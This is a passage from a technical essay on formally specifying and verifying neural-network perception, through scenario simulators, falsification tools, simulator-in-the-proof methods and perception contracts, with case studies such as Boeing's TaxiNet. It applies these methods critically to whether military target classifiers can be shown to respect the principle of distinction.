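| 3 | Three possible kinds of weather | Which of them occurs |
| 4 | The camera's position, its direction (north) and its reach of 1,500 metres | Nothing |
| 5 | A point on the part of the treeline that the camera covers | Which point |
| 6 | An armoured vehicle at most five metres to the left of that point | The gap and the direction the vehicle faces |
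| 7 | A truck on a road in view, pointing along the road | Its place on the road |
| 8 | Less than 40 metres between the two vehicles | Their exact distance |
| 9 | In at least 30 per cent of scenes, more than 800 metres between camera and tank | Which scenes these are |

A lawyer or a tank commander who read these nine lines might object that the truck never leaves the road or that there is no snow.

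The program serves as the precondition P, since it determines which scenes a claim covers. It also determines how often each kind of scene occurs, so engineers can make claims such as "the classifier is right in 95 per cent of these scenes". That percentage depends on the probabilities in the program, so if the author made rain less likely, the percentage would change even though the classifier had not.

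The 2019 version of Scenic counts an object as "in view" if it lies within the camera's range and angle of view, even if something else blocks the line of sight. The truck might hide the tank completely in the image, and the scene parameters would still list the tank.

### The search for failures

Scenic produces scenes but does not judge what happens in them. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, combined it with a simulator, a search method and a way of scoring the results. Their toolkit, VerifAI, works in a loop:

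1. A *sampler* picks a scene, usually within the limits of a Scenic program.
2. The simulator runs the whole system in that scene. It renders an image, the network processes it, the controller acts, the vehicle moves, and the simulator renders the next image.
3. A monitor scores the run against a requirement in temporal logic.
4. The sampler receives the score and may use it to choose the next scene.
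5. If the run broke the requirement, VerifAI records its scene parameters as a new row in an *error table*.

VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box. It only needs to send in a scene and get back a record of what happened, so the group could connect it to several driving, robotics and flight simulators.

The score measures how strongly the requirement holds. For the braking requirement with Δ at 2.5 metres, a natural score is the car's smallest distance from any object while it moves, minus Δ. If the car comes no closer than 3.1 metres to anything, the score is 0.6. If it comes within 1.9 metres, the score is −0.6 and the run counts as a failure. A pass or fail result would treat a run that passes by a centimetre the same as a run on an empty road. The score distinguishes them, so a search can move towards scenes with lower scores until it finds one below zero.

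*Passive* samplers choose scenes without using the score. They include random choice and the Halton sequence, a fixed series of points that spreads evenly over the available range. *Active* samplers use earlier scores to choose the next scene. For example, cross-entropy sampling starts with a distribution over scenes and shifts it step by step towards the scenes that scored badly. Bayesian optimisation, also active, uses the scores so far to estimate where low scores are likely and samples there next.

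Dreossi and colleagues note that passive samplers are better for finding varied failures, while active samplers are better for quickly finding many similar ones. Only random samples from the scenario program estimate how often the system fails in the scenes that the program describes. If 60 per cent of an active sampler's scenes end in failure, that figure mostly reflects how well the sampler has learned which scenes cause failures.

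The whole procedure is *falsification*, an automated search for simulated cases that break a requirement. Unlike the ACAS Xu proofs, it cannot rule out a counterexample. If a sampler finds none in 4,000 runs, the next run may still fail. Seshia and colleagues count such searches as formal verification in a broad sense, because the requirement is formal even though the search is not exhaustive. Readers of a weapons review could easily take "formal verification" to mean that the system had been proved to meet the requirement.

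### The orange car

In one test, Dreossi and colleagues applied the loop to a simulated car approaching a broken-down vehicle behind a row of traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to change lanes when that distance was less than 15 metres. The car was required to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot the new lane. The sampler could move and turn the objects slightly, repaint the broken-down vehicle, and change the approaching car's speed and reaction time.

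It found that the network did not detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. Nobody had suggested this combination in advance, but the failure is easy to understand and could happen on a real road. An engineer can correct it by adding pictures of cones in front of orange vehicles to the training data. A failure caused by tiny changes to thousands of pixels would have given her much less information about how to correct the network.

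In another test, the group reconstructed a March 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona. A driver turning left hit a self-driving car that was going straight through an intersection, after two lanes of stopped traffic had blocked their view of each other. The scenario program placed the cars as in the accident but varied their exact positions. From the simulated runs, the engineers could work out how early a warning from the intersection would have to arrive for the car to avoid the crash reliably. The requirement, the variations and the answer all refer to the scene rather than to pixels.

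### A car detector in a video game

The first large Scenic experiments, in 2019, used scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Fremont and colleagues tested squeezeDet, a network that draws a box around each car in an image. They used the game's record of where each car was to measure the network's *precision*, the share of its boxes that matched a car in the scene, and its *recall*, the share of cars in the scene that it found.

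They trained the network on 4,000 images of one to four cars in varied conditions, then wrote two narrower programs, one for sunny scenes at noon and one for rainy scenes at midnight. Precision fell from 85.7 per cent on the sunny scenes to 72.8 per cent on the rainy ones, while recall hardly changed (94.3 against 92.8 per cent). The network found nearly as many of the cars in the rainy scenes but drew more false boxes.

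Their next program produced scenes in which one car partly hid another. They took 5,000 images that other researchers had made by letting the game's cars drive at random, and replaced 250 of them with images of partly hidden cars. Averaged over eight training runs, precision rose from 62.8 to 68.9 per cent on such scenes and stayed at about 73 per cent on ordinary ones. Replacing one image in 20 had a visible effect, though its exact size is uncertain because results varied by several points between runs.

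One experiment began with an image in which the network had drawn three boxes around a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle. Fremont and colleagues wrote nine programs that each kept some features of the scene and varied the rest, and generated 150 images from each. When only the background varied, precision was 50.5 per cent, so the mistake persisted against other backgrounds. When the car's model and colour varied, precision rose to 80.3 per cent. Further comparisons suggested that the short distance and the viewing angle also contributed.

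They then replaced a tenth of the training images with images of cars close to the camera. Precision on the general test set rose from 82.9 to 87.4 per cent, although recall fell from 92.7 to 91.6 per cent. The usual remedy of adding cropped, mirrored and blurred copies of the failed image lowered precision to 78.7 per cent.

SqueezeDet is an old network, so these percentages are no guide to current detectors, but the method would work the same way on a newer one. An engineer could test a target classifier by starting from one tank that it missed and varying the hedge, the light and the angle separately to find which caused the error. However, SqueezeDet was trained and tested on images from the same game, so these experiments give no evidence about performance on photographs.

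### An aircraft that lost the centreline

Boeing supplied a more realistic case with TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway on the ground. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle relative to that line. A hand-written controller turns these two numbers into a steering command. Boeing built the system for the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency.

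Boeing required its neural-network taxiing system to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested the system in X-Plane, a flight simulator. The Berkeley researchers did not at first know which images Boeing had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data. The tests varied six scene parameters, of which two set the aircraft's position and the others set its direction, the cloud type, the rain and the time of day.

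Because many runs began away from the centreline, the researchers relaxed the requirement to:

F[0,10] G ( distance from the centreline ≤ 1.5 metres )

F[0,10] means "at some moment in the first ten seconds". The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline by the tenth second and stay that close until the run ended after 30 seconds. The score is therefore 1.5 minus the greatest distance from the centreline, in metres, between the tenth second and the thirtieth.

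The researchers simulated more than 4,000 random runs. The aircraft met the requirement in 55.2 per cent of them and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. These figures are not failure rates for ordinary service, because runs could start up to eight metres to one side and up to 30 degrees askew, which is much worse than an ordinary taxi run. The ranges were still fair, because the aircraft could always have reached the centreline in time.

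The error table helped identify the causes of poor performance. Performance was consistently poor in the early morning, when the light was dim. When the aircraft started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres down the runway, scores fell to around −30, which means it was more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map showed that another runway crosses there and interrupts the painted markings.

The aircraft also strayed on cloudless afternoons, which was harder to explain because the picture was bright and clear. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they ran the cloudless scenes again with shadows switched off in the simulator, the erratic performance disappeared. This test would be very hard to run at a real airport, where an experimenter would have to remove the shadow without changing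 the sunlight.

To find out whether the network or the controller was at fault, they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and angle from the simulator and repeated the failed runs. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so all the failures came from the network. This kind of test can trace a system-level failure to a single component if the simulator can supply the output that the component should have produced.

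Retraining improved the aircraft's performance. The researchers used as many training images as Boeing had, but drew them from their general scenario program. The aircraft then met the requirement in 82 per cent of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 3.9 per cent. With images chosen by the Halton sequence, which spreads samples evenly, the figures were 83 and 0.6 per cent. Performance no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds, but the aircraft still failed at the crossing, so the researchers wrote another program that produced more images from that stretch of runway.

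TaxiNet is the best evidence that the approach works on an industrial system. The analysis turned a vague worry about the network into a list of specific causes, and most of the remedies were simple. But TaxiNet was a favourable case, because the network outputs a distance and an angle. A surveyor could measure both on a real runway, so everyone agrees on what the correct output is. In that respect TaxiNet is closer to ACAS Xu than to a classifier that has to label something "tank" or "civilian".

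### Rules for when a detector fails

The TaxiNet researchers could read the causes off their graphs because only six parameters varied. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, automated this step for the car detector in the video game. They generated scenes from a Scenic program, ran the detector, and marked each image correct or incorrect by comparing the detector's boxes with the game's record. Using standard learning methods, they then found short rules, in terms of scene parameters, that separated the two groups. They added each rule to the program, so that it produced mostly successes or mostly failures.

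In one scenario, the detector was right in 72.3 per cent of all scenes. It was right in 82.3 per cent of scenes where the time was after 7.30 a.m., the weather was anything but "neutral", the car was at least 11.3 metres away, and its model was one of eight on a list. An engineer could use these conditions to decide when to trust the detector.

The largest improvement came from a rule that explains less. In another scenario, the detector was right in 65.3 per cent of all scenes and in 89.4 per cent of those in which the east–west map coordinate was at least −198.1. A related rule for failures, which also included a short distance and particular car models, raised the share of mistakes from 34.7 to 87.2 per cent. Both rules are short and precise, but they do not explain why the detector's performance depends on where in the imaginary city the scene is set. Something about the place must matter,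 such as a wall or a patch of shade that is not among the scene parameters. The method can only find explanations that use the parameters the scenario's author has defined.

A rule for a target classifier like "reliable beyond dawn, within 900 metres, at most a third hidden" would be valuable to a commander, but it would still only describe how often the classifier is right. The best rule in the experiments reached 96.2 per cent, so about one scene in 26 still went wrong.

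### Nineteen rules of the road

Recent work has moved from one requirement to many. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) collects 19 rules for driverless cars, from avoiding collisions to giving passengers a smooth ride. The benchmark also ranks the rules, because they can conflict. For example, a car may have to cross a line to avoid a scooter rider who has fallen into the road. Each rule has a weight of 2 to the power m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and a run's error value is the sum of the weights of all broken rules.

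The researchers chose 200 common traffic scenarios to represent a much larger set of combinations. They added 27 near-accidents from collision reports that companies had filed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, drafted the Scenic program for each near-accident in about 30 seconds, and most drafts needed only small corrections. Drafting programs this way would save time for anyone who wants thousands of military scenarios, although someone still has to check that each draft matches the report.

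Two driving programs then ran the benchmark scenarios, with 30 runs for each scenario. Depending on the program and the type of scenario, between 76.6 and 99.3 per cent of the runs broke at least one rule. Violations ranged from drifting slightly out of lane to hitting a pedestrian, so these figures make the driving sound worse than it was. Both programs were basic ones that came with a simulator or followed a fixed path, so the figures do not describe cars on sale.

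Chang and colleagues compared their ranked rules with people's choices between pairs of driving manoeuvres, and the two agreed about 81 per cent of the time. The study's most useful finding for specification is that a rule's wording can change which manoeuvre ranks higher. When they applied the rule about staying on the correct side of the road to the centre of the car instead of the whole car, the preferred manoeuvre changed in 69 cases. Either version is a reasonable translation of the same sentence in a highway code. Formal requirements can be written for whole systems, but whoever writes them still makes choices that affect the verdict.

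### From runways to weapons

DARPA has helped fund much of this research. Its Assured Autonomy programme helped fund VerifAI, TaxiNet and the survey by Seshia and colleagues, and its TIAMAT programme supported ScenicRules. The published applications, however, are civilian. The journal version of the Scenic article, by Fremont, Kim and colleagues, lists football-playing agents, aircraft taxiing, robot path planning and road vehicles, including tests on a real track. Published uses of Scenic or VerifAI on a military target classifier are hard to find, but armed forces keep much of their testing secret, so this is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

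Most of the method would transfer. Simulators can render tanks and trees, and an active sampler could search for the weather and the angle at which a classifier mistakes a bus for an armoured carrier. The obstacle is the requirement. "Keep 2.5 metres from any object" works for a car because it applies to every object alike. The corresponding rule for a weapon might be "never engage a protected person or object":

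G [ the weapon engages o ⇒ o is not protected ]

This is a system-level requirement in proper temporal logic, and VerifAI could score it. But it relies on "protected", one of the classes that nobody could define in pixels, so the definition is still missing when the requirement applies to the weapon instead of the classifier.

Some requirements for weapons avoid classes. "Never fire outside this area" and "never fire after the operator has cancelled" need only coordinates and a clock, and engineers can test both as they would test a braking distance. These requirements are worth having, but a weapon that met both could still kill a farmer inside the area.

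A car can brake for an object it cannot identify, and a weapon can hold its fire when it cannot identify a person. However, requiring this caution is not enough, because a car that never moves and a weapon that never fires would also comply. Developers therefore also have to require that the car reaches its destination and that the weapon engages enemy tanks. Both of the car's requirements can be stated using only coordinates, whereas the weapon's requirements have to name classes, namely protected people and enemy tanks.

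Driving also has this problem to some extent. The two collision rules in ScenicRules distinguish vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, from vehicles, because a car that cannot avoid both should spare the cyclist. These classes are much easier to recognise than "protected", since a cyclist is someone on a bicycle and nearly everyone who looks like a cyclist is one. A car could also use the simpler rule of hitting nothing.

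Seshia and colleagues mention a further condition that the braking requirement meets: it determines which sensors the car needs in order to check, while driving, that it is keeping its distance. A radar or laser can measure distance without the network under test. No sensor measures whether a person is protected, so a weapon in the field could not check its own compliance. The only estimate would come from the classifier whose mistakes the requirement is meant to catch.

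The simulator hides this difficulty because every object in it comes with a label. The treeline program labels its truck CivilianTruck, and VerifAI would count each simulated attack on that truck as a failure. The label affects the image only by selecting a three-dimensional model of a truck. The truck's legal status depends on facts about its driver and load, but the program contains only the label in their place. If another programmer used the same model, called it AmmunitionTruck and changed nothing else, the simulator would render the same pixels, but VerifAI would no longer count the attack as a failure.

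## The view that the simulator can be part of the proof

VerifAI checks only the scenes it samples, because it treats the simulator as a black box. But a simulator is a program, and verifiers are designed to reason about programs. In CAMUS, Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose including the simulator in the formula alongside the network. A successful proof would cover every image the simulator can produce, including those nobody has rendered.

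### From images to settings

They write the claim that an engineer would like to prove with two question marks:

for all x ∈ ?, Φ?(f(x)).

Φ stands for the required property. The question mark after ∈ takes the place of a set of images that nobody can describe, such as all those that show a pedestrian. The one after Φ is there because the property depends on where the pedestrians are, and an image does not come with a list of their positions. Including the simulator g removes both question marks:

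for all s ∈ S, Φ(s, f(g(s))).

S is the set of all permitted scene parameters. Since s contains the number and positions of the pedestrians, Φ can refer to them. For a target classifier, Φ could be "if the object type in s is 'tank', then f(g(s)) is 'tank'".

This avoids the circle in which a definition of "tank" would already be a perfect tank recogniser. A simulator defines "shows a tank" in pixel space: an image x shows a tank if some settings s with object type "tank" give g(s) = x. To apply that definition to a given image, a computer would have to search all the settings, which is hopeless. But "for every x, if such an s exists, then f(x) is 'tank'" is logically equivalent to "for every s with object type 'tank', f(g(s)) is 'tank'". The verifier can therefore work forwards from the settings without having to recognise what an image shows.

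### Perception and reasoning

Girard-Satabin and colleagues also suggest splitting the program f into two modules. The perception module p recovers the scene parameters from the image, and the reasoning module r decides what to do about them. Perfect perception would mean:

for all s ∈ S, p(g(s)) = s.

Engineers can check r separately, on inputs that have names, as in ACAS Xu. In a weapon, p might report a half-hidden armoured vehicle 800 metres away, and r would apply the rules of engagement. If a commander changed the rules, only r would need a new proof. Girard-Satabin and colleagues make the same point about countries with different traffic laws.

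Perception does not have to recover every parameter, since r can ignore decoration and image noise. It does not have to be exact either, provided that r can cope with small errors, so a weaker requirement is enough:

for all s ∈ S, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars measure how far apart two lists of settings are, and ε is the largest error allowed.

This tolerance also limits how much two scenes with the same image may differ. If g(s₁) = g(s₂), p returns the same answer for both scenes, and that answer can be within ε of both only if s₁ and s₂ are at most 2ε apart. The tank at 800 metres and the matching scale model at 80 metres differ in distance by 720 metres, so no perception module could meet a tolerance below 360 metres for both. Girard-Satabin and colleagues write that a simulator need not give every scene its own image once there is a tolerance, but this is true only if scenes with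 the same image are nearly alike. Object types have no useful tolerance, because nothing lies halfway between a tank and a decoy. If two objects of different types can produce the same image, whoever writes the specification has to exclude such pairs of scenes from S or put both objects in one class.

### Sixteen pixels

The simulator in CAMUS's tiny worked example is a short Python script that draws obstacles as single white pixels on a square black image. The bottom half of the image is a danger zone. The network should output "change direction" if this zone contains at least one white pixel, and "no change" otherwise.

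At four by four pixels, a size that is easy to count, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible images. If the bottom half stays black, the eight pixels in the top half can still form 2⁸ = 256 patterns. So 256 images call for "no change" and the other 65,280 for "change direction". By the paper's recipe, the network would have 16 inputs and two hidden layers of eight and four nodes. With the pixels numbered row by row, the claim that it never misses an obstacle is:

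for all x ∈ {0, 1}¹⁶, (x₉ = 1 or x₁₀ = 1 or … or x₁₆ = 1) implies f(x) = "change direction".

A counterexample would be an image with a white pixel among the last eight for which the network outputs "no change".

Girard-Satabin and colleagues released a preprint in 2019 without results, promising to add them in later versions. The version published in 2020 gives results for images of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 pixels. The fastest of four solvers took 0.04, 30.2 and 434 seconds respectively to prove that the network never misses an obstacle. None of the others finished the 7×7 case within an hour.

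This result covers only missed obstacles, and a network that always output "change direction" would also never miss one. There is no separate result for false alarms, which in a weapon are the mistakes that violate the principle of distinction.

The paper also leaves unclear how many images the largest proof covers. It counts 19,650 possible images at seven by seven pixels, the number with at most three obstacles, and a computer could try all of those in about a second. But the published part of the formula only requires each pixel to be black or white, which allows 2⁴⁹ images, or more than 500 trillion. Trying those at a million per second would take about 18 years, so a seven-minute proof would be much faster than trying every image.

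A bigger problem is that the script itself is not in the formula. The researchers built a tool that translates networks into logic automatically, but they wrote the constraints on the pixels by hand and left the translation of simulators to future work. They could write the constraints by hand because "obstacle" means "white pixel" in their example, so the definition was never missing. The example shows that the logic works, but not that anyone can apply it to a renderer. The project's web page, LRI's *Formal proofs of neural networks trained with simulators*, lists larger images as "in progress", and CEA List's *Trusted AI* (September 2020) named a full-scale system as the next stage.

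### A road and a camera

*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) includes a simulated camera in its proof. The scene contains a flat road with a centreline and two side lines. The camera's height is fixed, and the only two scene parameters are its sideways offset and its angle. The offset ranges up to about two metres either way, if one unit is taken as five centimetres, and the angle up to 60 degrees either way. The camera produces grey images of 32 by 32 pixels. A network with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 nodes estimates the offset and the angle from each image.

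Their method, Tiler, works as follows:

1. It divides the range of camera positions into 960,000 small cells, each 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees.
2. For each cell, it calculates the darkest and brightest value that every pixel can take. As the camera moves within the cell, the line of sight through a pixel sweeps over a patch of road, and the brightness of that patch gives the limits.
3. A solver finds the largest and smallest estimates that the network can output for any image within those limits.
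4. Tiler compares these estimates with the positions in the cell, which gives an upper bound on the error.

The verification took about 15 hours on 40 processors. It proved that the offset error never exceeds 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres, and that the angle error never exceeds 7.13 degrees. In 99 per cent of the range, the offset error is provably within about 13 centimetres. The largest offset error that Yang and Rinard found by sampling was about 46 centimetres, so the proved limit is cautious but reasonable. It is higher than the sampled error partly because the pixel limits also allow images that the camera could never take.

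This is a proof of the kind that CAMUS calls for, with a tolerance for each parameter, and the readable quantities pass through a model of the camera. But the computing time rises steeply with the number of parameters. Dividing a third parameter into 100 steps would multiply the work by 100, to about two months on the same processors. The TaxiNet tests varied six parameters, and adding the four needed to match them, at 100 steps each, would take about 170,000 years.

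Yang and Rinard also consider how to tell whether the proof covers a particular image. They know of no practical way to decide whether their camera could have taken it, but a computer can easily check whether it falls within the pixel limits of some cell. If it does, the network's estimate is close to one that is correct for a similar image. A weapon could use this check to reject images unlike any that the proof covers. The number of photographs that pass would depend on how closely simulated images match measured ones.

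### Cameras as equations and as networks

Most later work concerns vehicles, especially aircraft that use cameras to taxi or land. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several ways to include the camera in the verification.

One approach is to describe the camera with geometry. NNLander-VeriF, a tool for verifying landing systems, uses the equations of a pinhole camera, which relate an aircraft's position to where the runway appears in the picture. It rewrites the camera as a neural network and joins it to the network that controls the aircraft. Existing verifiers can handle the combined network, which takes a position as input. But the camera model includes the runway, so engineers have to rebuild it for a different scene. According to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*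 (2025), the tool only handles simple image transformations.

Another method in the survey keeps the scene separate from the camera and represents the surroundings by triangles, as a video game does. Because a very small camera movement may leave every pixel unchanged, the verifier can divide space into regions from which the camera takes identical pictures and process only one picture per region. The largest scenes had up to 800 triangle edges and took about an hour. A later version stores a range for each pixel instead of a single picture and handles much larger problems.

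Engineers can also train a network to imitate the camera. Mitra and colleagues describe doing this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from the training images. After training, the generator turns an aircraft's position into a plausible view of the taxiway. Engineers connect it to the steering network and verify the combination, again with a position as the input. This verification proved that a simulated taxiing system was safe for the images the generator can produce. A separate measurement estimates how many plausible images the generator misses. Later methods join several time steps into one large network or treat time as continuous, which stops small overestimates from accumulating.

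A learned generator can reproduce stains and shadows that nobody would think to write into equations. But somebody still has to show that the generator is right, just as they would for a larger network that defines "tank".

Two papers start with a photograph instead of a scene. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), g transforms one correctly labelled image geometrically, and the verifier tries to prove that the label holds for a range of transformations. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) calculates limits for homographies, the distortions that appear when a camera photographs a flat surface from different positions. This would suit a red cross on a panel but not a tank, because stretching a picture of the tank's left side never reveals its front.

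### Every view from a range of positions

A proof about tanks needs a renderer that can show solid objects in detail. The best-developed attempt uses *Gaussian splats*, which represent a scene as a cloud of soft, partly transparent coloured blobs. A computer can learn the cloud from photographs and render it from new viewpoints. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) calculate limits on the value of every pixel for all camera positions within a given range.

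To render a picture, the computer moves every blob into the camera's frame of reference, projects it onto the image, calculates its contribution to each pixel, and blends the colours from front to back. Li and colleagues replace each operation with upper and lower limits that hold for the whole range of positions. Blending is the hardest part, because the order of the blobs may change as the camera moves. If several blobs could be at the front, a simple method treats them all as being at the front, and the pixel may come out impossibly bright. Li and colleagues therefore compare the blobs in pairs instead of sorting them. In a small test with three blobs, this lowered the upper limit on a pixel's red value from 0.653 to 0.575, while the highest value in sampled pictures was 0.574.

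In larger scenes the limits are much looser. The table gives four of the tests. The "gap" is the distance between the upper and lower colour limits, averaged over all pixels. A gap of zero means the colour is known exactly, and a gap of 1.73 means it could be anything from black to white.

| Scene | Blobs | Camera movement, either way | Image in pixels | Time | Proved gap | Gap in sampled pictures |
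|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego bulldozer | 56,989 | 0.1 in all directions | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Airport | 878,217 | 0.5 in all directions | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Garden | 524,407 | 0.05 in one direction | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | 0.002 in all directions | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

In ten of the 13 tests of this kind, the limits for at least one pixel ran from black to white. Loose limits are still correct, since every image from the permitted positions lies within them. But a verifier would have to check a classifier on everything within the limits, and most of that looks nothing like a garden. The proof can then fail because of images that no camera position produces, even if the classifier is right about all the real renderings.

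Dividing the range into smaller parts tightens the limits but takes longer. In the bulldozer test, 0.1 corresponds to ten centimetres, so 45 minutes covered a cube with sides of 20 centimetres. At that rate, one cubic metre of camera positions would take almost four days. A useful theorem about tanks would have to cover all sides of the vehicle and distances that vary by a kilometre.

Li and colleagues also found that long, thin blobs made the limits much worse, so they retrained one scene to avoid them. The fix is sensible, but it changes the scene to suit the proof, so engineers who did the same with a tank would need to check that the result still looked like a tank.

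The method can vary the scene as well as the camera. In one experiment, the researchers let two trees move by a metre, and in another they let the trees' colour change. Their 2025 study covers only the images and does not include a classifier. In *Abstract Rendering*, a follow-up with the same main title, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) carry the limits through neural networks, including classifiers and networks that estimate position. In their slides, Ji and colleagues say they aim to determine for which camera positions and scenes a network is reliably correct and for which it is not. A weapons reviewer could probably do more with this information than with a single yes or no.

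### Perception contracts

Another approach leaves the image out of the proof. A *perception contract* sets a limit on the error in the network's estimate, and engineers prove that the rest of the machine is safe as long as the error stays within that limit. A contract for a lane-keeping car might require the estimated distance from the centre of the lane to be within 30 centimetres of the true distance. Engineers can then use established methods from control theory to prove that the car stays in its lane whenever the contract is met.

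The contract has the same form as the tolerance requirement in CAMUS, which CAMUS would prove for every simulated image. In the methods that Mitra and colleagues survey, engineers instead construct the contract to fit recorded or simulated data as well as possible while still guaranteeing safety. Mitra and colleagues point out that network verifiers cannot prove a contract, because it compares the estimate with the true value, which the image does not contain. The safety proof is valid, but it assumes that the contract holds, which has only been measured on data.

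A contract can allow larger errors where they do no harm, and it can show where a system should not operate. Engineers start with a wide range of conditions and narrow it until both the data and the safety proof support the contract. The survey reports that this process identified lighting conditions and sun angles in which an automated landing system is safe. A similar limit on use, such as "only in daylight and above a certain sun angle", would be valuable in a weapons review.

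Contracts help vehicles because a controller can correct for errors. An aircraft that misjudges its position by a metre can adjust its course a second later. A weapon that engages whatever its classifier labels as a target can't correct a mistake this way. To prove that it never engages a protected person, engineers would need a contract under which the classifier never labels a protected person as a target, which is just as hard to satisfy as the original requirement. Requiring the same label in ten frames in a row would relax the contract a little, but a farmer who looks like a fighter in one frame will probably look like one in the next nine.

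### What a theorem about tanks would mean

Suppose that all the computing problems were solved and a verifier proved the following:

for all s ∈ S, if the object type in s is "tank", then f(g(s)) is "tank".

Suppose also that S allows 12 vehicle models, distances from 500 to 1,500 metres, any direction, three kinds of weather and at most half of the vehicle hidden. The theorem then means that the network with these weights assigns the label "tank" to every image that this version of the renderer makes from these models under these conditions. If the distances and angles vary continuously, the theorem covers infinitely many scenes, which no test could do.

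The proof does not cover a thirteenth model, or any image outside g(S), the set of images the renderer can make from S. It also stops applying when engineers retrain the network or change the renderer. Mitra and colleagues list transferring proofs from one version of a network to the next as an open problem.

Distinction also needs a second theorem, that no scene without a military objective receives a target label. That theorem would cover only the buses, tractors and people in the simulator's library. If the library also contained a wreck identical on the outside to a working tank, no classifier could satisfy both theorems, and the author would have to decide how the specification treats wrecks. Someone testing the classifier on a set of photographs might never have to make that decision.

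The proof would also expose careless preconditions. It has to cover the scene in which a truck hides the tank completely, even if a sampler might never produce that scene. The specification would therefore need another condition, for example that at least 100 pixels of the image belong to the tank. A renderer can count those pixels because it tracks which object each one came from.

### Where the definition went

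An obvious objection is that using a simulator only moves the definition. Nobody could write down what a tank looks like, so somebody built 12 models, labelled them tanks and proved that a network classifies them as tanks. The models count as tanks because the person who built them judged that they do. Girard-Satabin and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that the settings for a pedestrian specify what a pedestrian is "according to the inner workings of g".

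The objection is correct, but the new location has advantages. An officer who knows tanks can turn the 12 models round on a screen and point out that none of them is a Strv 103, that all of them are clean, and that none has branches tied to its hull. Engineers can then add what is missing and run the proof again. Nobody can find such omissions by inspecting the 138 million weights of VGG-16. The officer can also check all 12 models by eye, which nobody could do for every picture that a sensor might deliver. The proof extends the judgement about those models to every view of them that the renderer can produce.

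How well this reply works depends on the kind of simulator. The settings in s are easy to read, and so is a road made of three lines. A renderer is a long program that few reviewers could follow, although they can compare its pictures with photographs. A cloud of 750,000 blobs has no part labelled "tank" until a person marks which blobs belong to the vehicle. A learned generator is even harder to inspect, because its representation of a taxiway is spread across its weights, as the classifier's is. The simulators most likely to produce realistic pictures often have the definitions that are hardest for people to check and challenge.

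## The view that partial requirements and measured performance are enough

Engineers use machine learning for vision largely because nobody can specify the task. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) make this point in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They leave "car" undefined and state properties that a car recogniser must have and that a program can check. Each property is a *partial specification*, a necessary condition for correct recognition but not a definition of it.

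Military testers reached a similar position decades earlier, without the formal logic. They record known vehicles under listed conditions, count the classifier's mistakes, and accept it if it makes few enough. Neither approach proves that a classifier recognises tanks, but supporters of this view think a reviewer doesn't need that proof.

### Changes that leave the object the same

Moving a tank ten pixels to the left in a picture does not turn it into a bus. An *invariance* requirement states this for a set of test images D and a list of harmless changes T:

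for all x ∈ D and all t ∈ T, f(t(x)) = f(x).

For camera images of a tank, T might contain shifts of up to ten pixels, mirror images and small changes in brightness. Seshia and colleagues express the same idea by dividing the possible images into groups and requiring all images in a group to receive the same label. In their example, a network reports whether an image contains a car, and its answer should not depend on where the car is or how large it appears.

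This test works on unlabelled images. A program alters each image, runs the classifier on both versions and compares the outputs, so an army could use hours of drone footage that no analyst has looked at. If shifting an image slightly changes the label from "tank" to "truck", at least one of the labels is wrong.

Matching labels prove much less, because both may be wrong, as with local robustness. A classifier that labels every vehicle "tank" meets the requirement for any list of changes, and so does one that consistently mistakes buses for tanks.

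Whoever writes T also has to know the sensor. Changes of scale suit a camera, because distant objects look smaller. In a synthetic aperture radar image, an object's size does not depend on its distance. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, a seven-metre tank is about 23 resolution cells long whether the aircraft is five kilometres away or fifteen. A radar classifier that ignored scale would lose the vehicle's length, one of the better clues. Rotation is also unsafe, because a tank that turns on the spot presents different surfaces to the radar, so its new image is not a rotated copy of the old one.

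The formula covers only the images in D because, if it covered all of pixel space, small permitted steps would add up, as they do in semantic robustness.

### Changes that people tolerate

An engineer who writes an invariance requirement has to decide how much frost or blur is still harmless. Hu and colleagues take that limit from people. They measure the *visual change* Δ between an image x and an altered version x′ with VIF, a standard score for how much visual information survives an alteration:

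Δ(x, x′) = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

They then state two requirements, each with its own limit on Δ:

- *Correctness preservation*: on altered images with Δ ≤ t₁, the classifier must be at least as accurate as on the originals.
- *Prediction preservation*: on altered images with Δ ≤ t₂, the classifier must keep its original label at least as often as it does on images that have barely changed.

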